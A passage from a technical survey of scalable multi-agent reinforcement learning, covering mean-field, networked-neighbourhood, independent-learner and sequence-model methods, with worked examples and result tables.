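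The proof also needs the temperature to stay above a fixed level in the step showing that the mean actions settle, while the condition about greedy policies has it fall to zero. The theorem states that the estimates converge to the exact Nash values, although the method drops the remainder. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) later proved a weaker result under the same condition on stage games. They showed that the estimates end up within a bounded distance of the Nash values, and that the bound grows with the typical gap between an individual action and the average.

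### The original experiments

In the Gaussian squeeze task, N agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward depends only on the total x:

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

The best total is about 445. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with three kinds of independent learner and a version of MADDPG for discrete actions, which they call MAAC. Iqbal and Sha's attention critic is a different method with the same abbreviation. With 100 agents, all six methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned good allocations and the other four learned nothing.

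Yang and colleagues explain the gap by the noise from hundreds of exploring agents. But the best total stays the same as N grows, so the task also changes. A hundred agents choosing at random reach 450 on average, which earns about 98 per cent of the best possible reward, so the smallest test hardly separates the methods. Five hundred agents choosing at random reach about 2,250, where the reward is zero to more than thirty decimal places, so they can't learn from it that they should lower the total. The larger tests therefore measure exploration as well as resistance to noise. They also suit a method based on averages unusually well, since an agent that knows its own action and the average of all the others can calculate the total exactly.

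Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q with a conventional physics simulation on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, using 400 agents on a 20 by 20 grid. Each agent is a tiny magnet that points up or down and gets a higher reward when its neighbours point the same way. At low temperature nearly all the magnets aligned, and at high temperature they pointed at random. The change occurred at a temperature of about 1.2 in both MF-Q and the simulation, and MF-Q's value estimates were least accurate near that point. The reward depends only on an agent's own direction and the sum of its neighbours' directions, so using the mean action loses nothing. The experiment therefore shows that 400 agents can learn together this way, but it does not test the approximation.

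In the battle game, a harder test, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 5 for a kill and 0.2 for an attack, with small penalties for moving, missing and getting hit. Each method trained for 2,000 rounds against itself, and the trained armies then fought each other in 2,000 rounds of cross-play. Yang and colleagues left out MADDPG because agents die during a battle and its critic cannot handle a changing number of agents. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic method. The ranking stayed the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more here than whether the agents used the mean action.

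### When one neighbour matters more than the rest

None of these tasks has a neighbour whose choice matters more than the others'. In a simple game that does, an agent and its neighbours each choose left or right at the same moment. One neighbour is the leader, and the agent earns 1 if it matches the leader and 0 otherwise. Everyone else chooses at random. An agent that knows the leader's choice can always earn 1. An agent that knows only the mean action can do no better than follow the majority, in which the leader counts no more than any other neighbour.

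| Neighbours, including the leader | Success when following the leader | Best success using the mean action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 21 | 100% | 59% |
| 101 | 100% | 54% |

With a hundred neighbours, the average is barely more useful than guessing blindly, which succeeds half the time. The approximation gets worse as the team grows because the leader's share of the average shrinks while its importance stays the same. The same would happen if the agent had to dodge the one neighbour who is about to attack.

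Subramanian and colleagues give an example where MF-Q takes the wrong action. An agent earns 2 for pointing the same way as its left and upper neighbours, and loses 2 for pointing the same way as its right and lower neighbours. In situation one, the left and upper neighbours point up and the other two point down, so the agent should point up. In situation two, all four are reversed, so it should point down. The mean action is half up and half down in both situations, so MF-Q treats them the same. If situation one comes up twice as often, MF-Q learns to always point up, which is wrong one time in three. It averages 0.67 per round, while an agent that could tell the neighbours apart would average 2.

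Averaging does less harm when an agent's observation shows where the leader is heading, because MF-Q averages only the actions and the agent's Q-function can still use the observation. Iqbal and Sha's attention experiments are consistent with this, since learned weights helped when an agent depended on one particular teammate.

### How the error shrinks with team size

Mean-field games and mean-field control both model populations so large that a single agent no longer affects the average. In a mean-field game, each agent pursues its own reward, and the solution is a policy that is a best response to the population that results when everyone follows it. In mean-field control, the agents cooperate, and a planner looks for one policy that gives the highest average reward.

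Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, proved that the solution for an infinite team works well for a team of N agents, with an error proportional to 1/√N. The error shrinks as the team grows because of the law of large numbers. If each agent is in a certain area with probability one half, the share of agents there typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points in a team of 100 and by 0.5 points in a team of 10,000. Yang and colleagues' derivation gives no such rate, because their bound on the remainder does not depend on N.

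In Gu and colleagues' model, the planner treats the whole population as one decision-maker. Its state is the share of agents in each local state, and its action is a rule giving the probability of each action in each local state. The problem no longer involves the number of agents, and the experience needed for learning depends on the numbers of local states and actions. On a network traffic congestion task, their algorithm outperformed the existing methods when there were more than about 50 agents.

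The proof requires all agents to be identical and the rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the shares. A bridge that collapses when more than half the agents stand on it violates the smoothness condition. If each agent steps onto the bridge with probability one half, the chance of a collapse stays near one half however large the team is, so the average does not determine the outcome.

Errors can also build up over time. If the agents' next states depend on the current shares, a random deviation in one step feeds into the next. A deviation that doubles at every step grows a million-fold in 20 steps. Because the error shrinks only as 1/√N, cancelling that growth would take about a trillion times as many agents. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) proves an exponential lower bound on the approximation error for mean-field games in which the transitions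 depend on the population, and warns that the analysis has limited practical use if N must be astronomically large. It also proves that some finite-horizon mean-field games are as hard to solve as a game with N players if they lack a property called monotonicity, which roughly means that agents prefer to avoid crowds.

### Several types of agent, and a leader outside the average

Subramanian and colleagues' remedy is to keep one mean action for each type of agent:

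Qᵢ(s, **a**) ≈ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā₁, …, ā_M)

where ā_m is the average over the neighbours of type m. With three types and five actions, the Q-function takes in 15 numbers about its neighbours. In the case with two friendly and two hostile neighbours, the two averages are "all up" and "all down", and the agent can tell the situations apart.

When agents are grouped into types, each with its own mean action, the error bound depends on the average distance between an agent's action and its type's mean action. Suppose half the neighbours always go up and half always go down. With a single type, the mean action is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from every agent's action. If each half is its own type, the distance is zero. Adding types never loosens the bound, and with one type per agent the method is exact, but the averaging no longer saves anything.

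The multi-type method was tested in games with four competing teams of 72 agents, where each team earned extra reward for killing members of one rival team. Every learning method trained for 2,000 episodes and then controlled one team in 1,000 games. The multi-type method won 60 per cent of these games against MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. In a predator-prey game, the agents did not know each other's types, so the algorithm grouped them by their recent actions. This worked because prey mostly moved and predators mostly attacked. The algorithm did no better than the other methods for the first 600 episodes, while the groups still behaved similarly, and then overtook them. Its final lead was smaller than in the games with known types.

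All the types in these methods share the same action space, and Subramanian and colleagues leave different action spaces to future work. Theoretical work allows more variation. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends mean-field control to K classes, each with its own rewards and transitions. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder than Single-Agent RL* (2024) uses a model in which each type also has its own states and actions. Both still need many identical agents in each class, because the law of large numbers must hold for each class's average.

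A leader is a class with one member, so there is nothing to average. *Deep Teams* (2019) treats a leader this way and notes that its random moves affect everyone at once, which makes even an infinite crowd unpredictable. Models with a few such "major" agents and many ordinary "minor" ones are called major-minor models. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) developed a learning algorithm for the competitive case, and *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) developed one for teams.

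In the team version, the major agent has its own state and policy, and each minor agent's policy takes the major agent's state as an input separate from the average. When the minor agents have finitely many states, the approximation error again shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of minor agents. In one of the five test tasks, drones collect packages and bring them to a moving truck, which is the major agent. With 20 drones, the method scored 1,479, compared with 804 for MAPPO and 735 for IPPO. It scored best in three of the tasks, but MAPPO or IPPO beat it in the other two, which also had a major agent.

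The policies trained with 300 minor agents also ran without further training in teams of 2 to 50. As the theory predicts, their scores approached those of a 500-agent team with increasing team size, so the approximation was worst in the smallest teams.

### Weighted averages and graphons

Sorting agents into types does not help when influence fades gradually, as it does between cars on a road. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly agents at positions x and y affect each other. The positions can be places on a road or abstract labels. Each agent then uses an average of the others weighted by W. Suppose a warehouse robot has a weight of 0.9 for the robot in its aisle and 0.3 for each of two robots elsewhere. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If only the robot in its aisle has stopped, the weighted average is 60 per cent stopped, while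 a plain average would be 33 per cent.

Computing such an average for each agent requires a pass over the whole population. In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) instead have each agent sample κ others, with probabilities given by the weights, and use only their states. Training also uses a small model with κ + 1 agents. Anand and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best graphon policy shrinks as 1/√κ, so quadrupling κ halves it. In a simulated warehouse with robots of unequal influence, the return rose steadily with κ.

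The guarantee is less practical than it sounds because the experience it requires grows as κ raised to the product of the number of local states and the number of actions. With ten local states and five actions, the exponent is 50, and even κ = 7 gives a 43-digit number. Anand and colleagues suggest letting κ grow with the logarithm of the population, which limits the experience required but tightens the bound very slowly. Going from a thousand agents to a million doubles κ from about 7 to 14 and cuts the bound by only 29 per cent. They also assume a simulator that the algorithm can query from any situation. For larger state spaces, they replace the table with learned features, which requires assuming a linear structure.

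Agents can also fail to coordinate, because each picks the action that would be best if its neighbours took the most favourable actions available in their states, but nothing ensures that they will.

An agent's own type can be part of its state, so a single shared Q-function can cover robots with different dynamics and rewards. However, the influence weights depend on fixed positions, so they suit aisles and roads better than settings where the threat comes from a different agent every few seconds.

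### What an agent must know about the others while acting

Most mean-field agents need more than their own observations after training, because the average is an input to the policy itself.

| Method | What an agent needs besides its own state or observation |
|---|---|
| MF-Q | The share of its neighbours that took each action one step earlier |
| MF-AC | Nothing further |
| Multi-type MF-Q | The same shares for each type, and so the type of every neighbour |
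| Mean-field control | The share of the whole population in each local state |
| Major-minor control | The share of minor agents in each region, and the major agent's state |
| Graphon subsampling | The influence weights, and the current states of κ agents drawn afresh at every step |

Robots that can see each other move can work out the MF-Q input with their own sensors, at least for nearby neighbours. The one-step delay in this input matters little when neighbours change their behaviour slowly, but it matters a great deal when they all react at once. For example, if ten cars each observe that the left road was empty one step earlier, all ten may turn left.

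Mean-field control needs information about agents that may be far out of sight, so a real system would have to broadcast it. The message can be short: in most of the major-minor tests, it consisted of the share of agents in each of 49 regions, however many agents there were, plus the major agent's state. Graphon subsampling needs only a few messages per agent, but each agent must be able to reach whichever others it draws.

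MF-AC avoids the problem because only its critic uses the mean action. In the battle game, though, it was much weaker than MF-Q.

### Mean-Field Diffuser

The largest recent experiments use averages to plan from recorded data. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. Here each example is an agent's path, meaning its states and actions over the next H steps, and the training favours paths that earned high rewards.

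Generating the paths of thousands of agents together is too hard to learn directly, so Mean-Field Diffuser starts with about √N noisy paths for N agents. It removes some of the noise, splits each path into several, and repeats until every agent has a path. Each path depends on the others through an average over the group. The agents carry out the first action of their paths, and the planner then replans from the new situation.

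Li and colleagues tested 100 to 10,000 agents on the Ising model, the battle game and a multi-step version of Gaussian squeeze. They compared ten methods on four grades of recorded data, from expert play to a mixture of expert and random play. Mean-Field Diffuser had the best score in 10 of 12 comparisons with 1,000 agents and in 11 of 12 with 10,000. The table shows results for 1,000 agents on medium-quality data, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the expert.

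| Method | Ising model | Battle | Gaussian squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-Field Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| Another diffusion model with an averaged group | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| MF-Q, adapted to recorded data | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Diffusion over all agents' paths jointly | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| Diffusion for each agent separately | 74.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

The other agents' average accounts for much of the result. When Li and colleagues removed the interaction between paths, the score fell by a mean of 25 points, and by 41 in Gaussian squeeze. At 10,000 agents, methods that model all the agents jointly scored below 20.

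The theoretical error from averaging grows as H²/√N, where H is the planning horizon and N is the number of agents, so doubling the horizon requires sixteen times as many agents to keep the error the same. This rate assumes that deviations do not grow much over the horizon. Without that assumption, the bound grows exponentially with H, as can also happen in the theory of mean-field games. Li and colleagues measured the growth of deviations in their three tasks and found that the assumption held.

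In these results, Mean-Field Diffuser learned from records of teams that MF-Q had already trained, so it still requires training a large team by trial and error or getting good data some other way. It also plans slowly, taking 0.8 seconds per step in the battle game with four high-end graphics processors, and it needs every agent's current state. All the agents it plans for must be identical, apart from the opposing army in the battle game, which enters as a separate average. Li and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work.

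## Ignoring distant agents: neighbourhood and network methods

Neighbourhood methods represent a few nearby agents individually and ignore the rest, whereas mean-field methods merge all agents into an average. In the game where an agent must match a leader, an agent that tracks its five nearest neighbours always succeeds if the leader is among them, and can only guess if the leader is farther away. The neighbours do not have to be alike, because each has its own place in the critic's input. Ignoring the other agents is safe only if the problem has locality, meaning that an agent's effect on another agent's value fades with the distance between them.

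### How influence fades with distance

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) proved in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* that this happens in a broad class of networks. Their agents sit at the nodes of a fixed network, such as roads that feed traffic into each other. Each agent has its own state and reward, and chooses its action based only on its own state. Its next state depends on its action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. The team's reward is the average of the agents' rewards.

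A disturbance therefore travels one link per step. If a jam forms six links away from agent i, it cannot change agent i's rewards before step 6, and the reward at step 6 is discounted by γ⁶. If every reward lies between 0 and r̄, the discounted rewards from step 6 onwards add up to at most γ⁶ r̄ / (1 − γ).

Let the κ-hop neighbourhood of agent i contain every agent within κ links of it, including agent i. The exponential decay property holds if, whatever policies the agents follow,

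| Qᵢ(s_near, a_near, s_far, a_far) − Qᵢ(s_near, a_near, s′_far, a′_far) | ≤ c ρ^(κ+1)

Here Qᵢ counts only agent i's own rewards. "Near" marks the states and actions inside the neighbourhood, and "far" marks those outside it. Changing everything outside the neighbourhood changes agent i's value by at most cρ^(κ+1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. In this model the property always holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄ / (1 − γ). It holds with a smaller ρ if the effect of the starting situation on each agent fades quickly.

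A truncated critic uses only the states and actions in the κ-hop neighbourhood. Its value is an average of the true values over the possible states and actions of the distant agents. Those true values differ by at most cρ^(κ+1), so their average is within cρ^(κ+1) of each one.

Qu and colleagues' algorithm trains one truncated critic per agent, which learns from that agent's own rewards and ignores everything outside its neighbourhood. Each agent then updates its policy using the critics of all agents within κ links, since those are the agents it can noticeably affect. Agents exchange information within κ links during training and none afterwards. With κ = 0, they are independent learners.

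### What a larger neighbourhood costs

Suppose γ and ρ are both 0.5 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so c is 2 and every value lies between 0 and 2. Each agent has two states and two actions, so there are four state-action combinations per agent. The table shows the size of one agent's critic if it stores a separate value for every combination in the neighbourhood, first for agents in a line and then for agents on a square grid.

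| κ | Largest error | Agents kept, line | Table entries, line | Agents kept, grid | Table entries, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 | 16,384 | 25 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 0.031 | 11 | 4,194,304 | 61 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

Each extra link in the neighbourhood radius κ halves the error. The size of each critic does not depend on the team size N, so a line of 1,000 agents needs more critics than a line of 20, but not larger ones. A single table for the joint states and actions of 100 agents would need 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. But the critics' tables still grow exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, so on a grid, tables are impossible even at κ = 3.

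Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, replaced the table with a short list of learned weights on chosen features. With a fixed number of features, a larger neighbourhood κ reduces the error from ignoring distant agents but can increase the error from representing more agents with the same features.

A ρ of 0.5 is also optimistic. Lowe and colleagues used γ = 0.95. If ρ is equally high, the guaranteed factor ρ^(κ+1) is still 0.74 at κ = 5, and κ must reach 54 to match the accuracy that ρ = 0.5 gives at κ = 3. This is a worst-case limit, and real systems may do much better, but the theory alone does not justify a small neighbourhood when agents plan far ahead.

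Qu and colleagues used γ = 0.7 in their tests. In the first, eight agents stood in a line and only the leftmost could earn a reward, which depended on a chain of states running back along the line. With κ = 0, the agents whose actions mattered received no learning signal. The gap to the best possible reward shrank exponentially as κ grew, up to about κ = 4, though most of the improvement came from raising κ from 0 to 1. In the second test, 36 users on a 6 by 6 grid sent data packets through shared access points, and two users who chose the same point at once blocked each other. The learned policies beat a standard hand-designed protocol, even though the protocol was given each access point's success rate and the learners were not. Again, κ = 1 clearly beat κ = 0, and κ = 2 added little.

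A team can perform badly even with accurate critics. Qu and colleagues proved only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policies no longer help, and that point can be a bad one, as in the earlier game with a good and a mediocre equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that two agents in such a game drift to the mediocre equilibrium if each initially chooses the better action less than a third of the time. They also prove that a strong enough bonus for random behaviour removes such traps, but the agents then maximise the reward plus the bonus instead of the reward alone.

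### MADDPG-K: the nearest agents only

MADDPG-K (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, April 2026) applies the same idea to MADDPG's neural-network critics, without a guarantee. At every step, the algorithm measures the distance between each pair of agents and records each agent's K nearest neighbours. Agent i's critic receives the observations and actions of agent i and its K nearest neighbours, sorted by distance. Training is otherwise the same as in MADDPG.

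The number of distances grows with N², from 435 pairs for thirty robots to 4,950 for a hundred, but each one takes only a few arithmetic operations, and the algorithm computes it once per step. MADDPG's computation also grows with N², because of the large matrix multiplications in every critic update. Jensen and Goppelsroeder timed MADDPG and MADDPG-K with identical network sizes and found that MADDPG-K's speed advantage widened beyond 45 agents.

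They describe the critic's input as constant in size, which is true if each observation has a fixed length. In *Simple Spread*, observations grow with the team, so the critic's input does too. With K = 2, it is 3 × (6N + 5) numbers for N robots, which is 69 for three robots and 555 for thirty. MADDPG's critic takes in 5,550 numbers for thirty robots, ten times as many.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder compared the methods on three tasks, averaging ten training runs each time:

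- In *Simple Spread*, with teams of 3 to 9 and K = 2, MADDPG-K earned as much reward as MADDPG or more at every size. The two were nearly identical with three robots, where K = 2 leaves nobody out. The lead was largest with five and shrank after that.
- In *Simple Adversary*, where a team hides its target from one opponent, they found no significant difference as N rose from 3 to 9, although MADDPG-K seemed to learn slightly faster.
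- In *Simple Tag*, a predator-prey game with four agents, MADDPG-K learned more smoothly but did not reach a higher reward than their own MADDPG. With K = 3, its critics still covered all four agents.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder think that MADDPG-K gains by focusing on the agents that matter most, and expect standard MADDPG to overtake it at some team size if K stays at 2. One reason to expect this is that every robot in *Simple Spread* loses reward when any landmark is uncovered, even one on the far side of the square, so a critic that covers three robots out of thirty cannot estimate how well the team is doing. The learning tests stopped at nine agents and only the timing test used larger teams, so the results show that MADDPG-K makes the critic faster for large teams, but not that large teams learn well.

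### One policy for a thousand buildings

Some tasks depend on all the agents jointly, however far apart they are. For example, a district of buildings may have to keep its average electricity use under a limit. A building 500 links away counts as much towards that average as the one next door, so a critic that ignores distant buildings cannot be used to enforce the limit.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, from May 2026, handles this by passing a single number, λ, between neighbouring buildings. Each building can draw power from the grid or a battery, or postpone its demand. For grid power, it pays the market price plus an internal penalty of λ per unit, which rises when the limit is at risk of being exceeded. The policy takes λ as an input and is trained on many values of it, so a trained building can respond to any of them without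 retraining.

After training, each building adjusts its own λ. Suppose the limit allows seven units per building. With the step size of 0.01 used in the tests, a building that draws ten units raises its λ by 0.03, and one that draws five lowers it by 0.02. Each building then moves its λ slightly towards its neighbours' average, so the values gradually come together across the network.

The method depends on separable dynamics, which in symbols means

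P(s′ | s, **a**) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × P_N(s_N′ | s_N, a_N)

The rewards and the limited quantity must also be sums over the agents. For a given λ, a building's future then depends only on its own state and actions. In the terms used above, κ = 0 gives no error, which is why one policy per building type was enough for districts of 7 to 1,000 buildings.

In one experiment, two of a district's seven buildings had double the demand of the others. Without the averaging step, agents ignored the rest of the network. Those two buildings pushed their λ to its maximum, and the district stayed under its limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With averaging, the district met both its limit and its demand, and its energy cost was within 0.1 per cent of that of a central controller that set one λ with full information.

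Other constrained methods let agents affect each other's states, but the largest team among the four that the researchers list had 20 agents. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) proves that exponential decay still holds when the value function includes penalties like λ, so truncated critics can also work in constrained problems. The proof takes the penalties as given, but the agents still have to find the right ones.

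### Long-range links, dense networks and undiscounted rewards

Exponential decay depends on effects crossing the network one link at a time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose links change at random from step to step and sometimes connect distant agents. If the chance of a link falls exponentially with distance and neighbourhoods do not grow too fast, the error still shrinks almost exponentially, in proportion to ρ^(κ/log κ).

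The method works poorly when distant agents often affect each other directly. Lin and colleagues' error limit depends on how soon an outside agent can affect agent i. Suppose that, at each step, there is a 10 per cent chance that some agent outside the neighbourhood directly affects agent i's reward, however large the neighbourhood is. With γ = 0.5, the limit is then at least 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 per cent of the largest possible value, compared with 1.6 per cent at κ = 5 in the earlier example.

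In a dense network, each agent's neighbourhood is large. If every agent is linked to every other, κ = 1 already includes the whole team, and the complexity is exponential in N again. Qu and colleagues say that such networks need further assumptions. Mean-field methods make one such assumption, that the agents are alike enough to average.

Moderately connected networks can also be a problem. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) proves exponential decay for continuous states and actions. But when (Δ − 1)ρ ≥ 1, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, some of its results need a faster decay than it can prove, so it assumes that decay. On a square grid, where Δ is 4, this happens when ρ is at least one third.

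All of these proofs rely heavily on discounting, but some problems have none. For example, a traffic authority may care about the average queue over a year, with every day counting equally. For such problems, Zhang and colleagues use a condition on how strongly each neighbour, and the agent's own state and action, can shift the agent's next state. Each influence is scored from 0 to 1, and the scores must add up to less than 1. A robot violates this condition even without neighbours, because two starting positions far enough apart always lead to different next positions, so its own influence scores 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so influence may still fade in a team of robots, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

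### Sparse communication

A team can pass distant agents' information along through a few links instead of ignoring it. *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPS, in which the agents sit on an imaginary ring and each may message only the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further round. In a team of 100, each agent has seven possible partners, which makes 700 links in place of 9,900, and information can still reach any agent within seven steps. A small network scores the possible links at every step and keeps the useful ones, and the agents learn their values with a method such as QMIX. In a battle game with 100 agents, SOPS won 98 per cent of test battles, compared with 93 per cent for a fixed schedule on the same ring that used one partner at a time. When Deng and colleagues randomly deleted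 half the messages, SOPS fell to 74 per cent and the fixed schedule to 46 per cent. They tested teams of 20 to 121 agents, and policies trained with 42 agents also worked in larger teams. Unlike Qu and colleagues' agents, these must keep communicating after training.

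## Independent learners, sequence models and the team sizes reached so far

Neighbourhood and mean-field methods shrink the information about other agents to a manageable size, while independent learners leave it out. Sequence models use a single network that takes in every agent's observation and chooses the team's actions one after another. Researchers have run both independent learners and sequence models with about a thousand agents.

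### Independent learners

Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent a Q-function of its own observation and action and trains it with the ordinary Q-learning rule, as if the other agents were not learning. IPPO does the same with PPO, so each agent has a policy and a critic that estimates future reward from that agent's observation alone. The agents usually share their weights and use agent IDs.

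Only the networks' inputs have to grow with the team. In cooperative navigation with N robots, a shared IPPO network takes 6N observation values and N ID values, or 21 inputs for three robots and 210 for thirty. Thirty robots also produce ten times as much experience per step as three, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to team size.

Independent learning doesn't correct for changes in teammates' behavior or for the noise their actions add to a shared reward. IQL won less than half as many games as QMIX on the StarCraft battles described earlier, but IPPO has done better than IQL's record would suggest. The software library *MARLlib* (2022) ran both independent methods on the same tasks as MAPPO and QMIX. The scores below are average returns, and higher is better.

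| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −197.6 | −65.7 | −66.3 | −189.3 |
| Speaker and listener | −44.1 | −38.3 | −34.4 | −25.7 |
| StarCraft, 10 units of three types | 12.1 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 18.3 |

In navigation, the type of learning algorithm mattered far more than centralisation. The two PPO methods, one with a central critic and one without, scored the same. The two Q-learning methods, one with a mixing network and one without, both did badly. In the other two tasks, where agents rely heavily on what particular teammates do, the methods with centralised training scored higher. Independent learning therefore seems to work nearly as well as centralised training when each agent can work out a good move from its own observation.

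### Choosing actions one after another

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT, 2022) generates a team's actions agent by agent, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. An encoder first processes all the agents' observations, and a decoder then produces each action based on the encoded observations and the actions already chosen. Choosing one agent's action at a time avoids a search over all joint actions.

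This works because of the advantage decomposition theorem, which Kuba and colleagues proved in 2021. The advantage of a joint action is the amount by which it beats the team's average behaviour. Let Q₁…ⱼ be the expected team return when agents 1 to j take given actions and the rest follow their usual policies. With no actions fixed, this is V, the value of the situation. With all N fixed, it is the value Q of the joint action. The theorem, as Formanek and colleagues write it out, is

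A(**τ**, **a**) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N, with Aⱼ = Q₁…ⱼ − Q₁…ⱼ₋₁

Each Aⱼ measures what agent j's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it. The Aⱼ sum to Q − V because every intermediate Q appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

In the earlier game, robots A and B earn 1 if they choose different landmarks and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random, V is 0.5. Robot A picks left, which is worth 0.5 as long as B still chooses at random, so A's advantage is 0. Robot B, given A's choice, picks right, which raises the value to 1, so B's advantage is 0.5. The two advantages add up to 0.5, the final value of 1 minus the original 0.5. If B had to choose without knowing A's move, left and right would look equally good, and B would have nothing to learn.

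The theorem holds for any shared reward and any order of agents, so it doesn't need the restrictions that VDN and QMIX place on the team value. If each agent in turn makes a change with a positive advantage, the team improves. This guarantee assumes exact advantages, which a neural network can only estimate. Steady improvement can also still end at a mediocre joint policy.

The ordering helps in the earlier game, where two agents earn 8 if both choose A, −15 if only one does and 0 otherwise. If both start at random, the expected reward V is about −5.8, and it is −7.3 when agent 1 chooses A, so the updates at first push agent 1 away from A. But agent 2 knows what agent 1 has chosen, so it can learn to reply to A with A, after which agent 1 earns 8 by choosing A. The pair finds the best joint action as long as agent 1 keeps trying A occasionally. In the same game, QMIX converges to a reward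 of 0.

Choosing actions in order takes time because the decoder has to run once per agent. With 1,024 agents, the last action cannot be chosen until the other 1,023 have been.

### Why attention runs out of memory

MAT relates agents to each other with attention, which scores every agent against every other. For N agents this takes N² scores, which is 1,024 for 32 agents, 262,144 for 512 and about a million for 1,024. MAT uses only the current time step. Adding a memory of past steps would take far more scores, since 32 agents over 128 steps form a sequence of 4,096 entries, which needs nearly 17 million.

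Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Sable*, replaced attention with retention, a mechanism from language modelling. In both, each agent has a key, a value and a query. An agent's output is a sum of the other agents' values, each multiplied by a score that comes from its own query and their keys. Attention then rescales the scores with a function called softmax so that they add up to one. Retention leaves this step out, and the sum can be rearranged:

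Σ (query · keyₘ) valueₘ = query · Σ (keyₘ valueₘ)

The sum on the right doesn't involve the query, so the algorithm can keep it as a running total without storing the individual scores. Suppose two robots have keys 1 and 2 and values 3 and 4, and a third has the query 0.5. Pair by pair, the result is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. The running total is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, and 0.5 × 11 is also 5.5. With softmax, each score's share depends on all the other scores for that query, so a running total wouldn't work. In a real network the keys and values are lists of numbers, and the running total is a square table that is the same size for three robots as for a thousand.

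*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) takes a similar approach, replacing all of MAT's attention blocks with Mamba, another sequence model with a fixed-size memory. The resulting model matched MAT's performance, and its computation grew linearly with the number of agents.

### How Sable works

Sable has an encoder and a decoder, and one round of training goes as follows:

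1. The encoder takes in all N observations at a time step, together with a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a code and a value estimate for each agent.
2. The decoder goes through the agents in order. For agent i, it combines agent i's code with the action it has just chosen for agent i − 1 and a running memory of earlier actions, and outputs agent i's action.
3. The environment carries out the joint action. After 128 steps, the algorithm works out how much better or worse the actions turned out than the value estimates predicted.
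4. It updates both networks with PPO's rule, using whole stretches of play and shuffling the order of the agents.

Sable multiplies its memory by a number below 1 between time steps, so old information fades, and resets it when an episode ends. Nothing fades within a time step, so an agent's place in the order doesn't affect how strongly its information counts.

For very large teams, Mahjoub and colleagues process one time step at a time and split the team into chunks of 32 agents. During training, retention still compares pairs of agents within each chunk, so a team of 1,024 needs 32 chunks × 32 × 32 = 32,768 scores, a thirty-second of what attention needs. But the encoder can no longer relate every agent to every other.

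### Sable's results

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with MAT, MAPPO, IPPO and, where they suited the task, QMIX and two off-policy actor-critic methods. They used 45 tasks from six environments, gave each method 40 tuning trials per task, and trained it ten times for 20 million steps. Sable was best on 34 tasks and MAT on three. Sable's main weakness was on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, where it scored 0.56 on a normalised scale and off-policy methods scored about 0.8. Mahjoub and colleagues attributed this gap to Sable's use of PPO.

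These 45 tasks measure quality more than scale, since the largest has 27 agents. When Mahjoub and colleagues removed Sable's memory of past steps on four of the tasks, Sable did about as well as ordinary MAT. Its lead therefore comes from that memory, and retention helps mainly by making the memory practical.

The scaling tests used two tasks in which each agent's observation does not get longer as the team grows. The first, foraging, ran with 32, 64 and 128 agents on grids that grew with the team, so that each agent had about 32 cells. Beyond 128 agents the simulation became too slow. The second task, Neom, was new and ran with 32, 512 and 1,024 agents. Each agent in Neom picks a number, and the team has to reproduce a repeating pattern such as 1, 0, 1, 0. The shared reward runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1, with a bonus for completing the pattern early.

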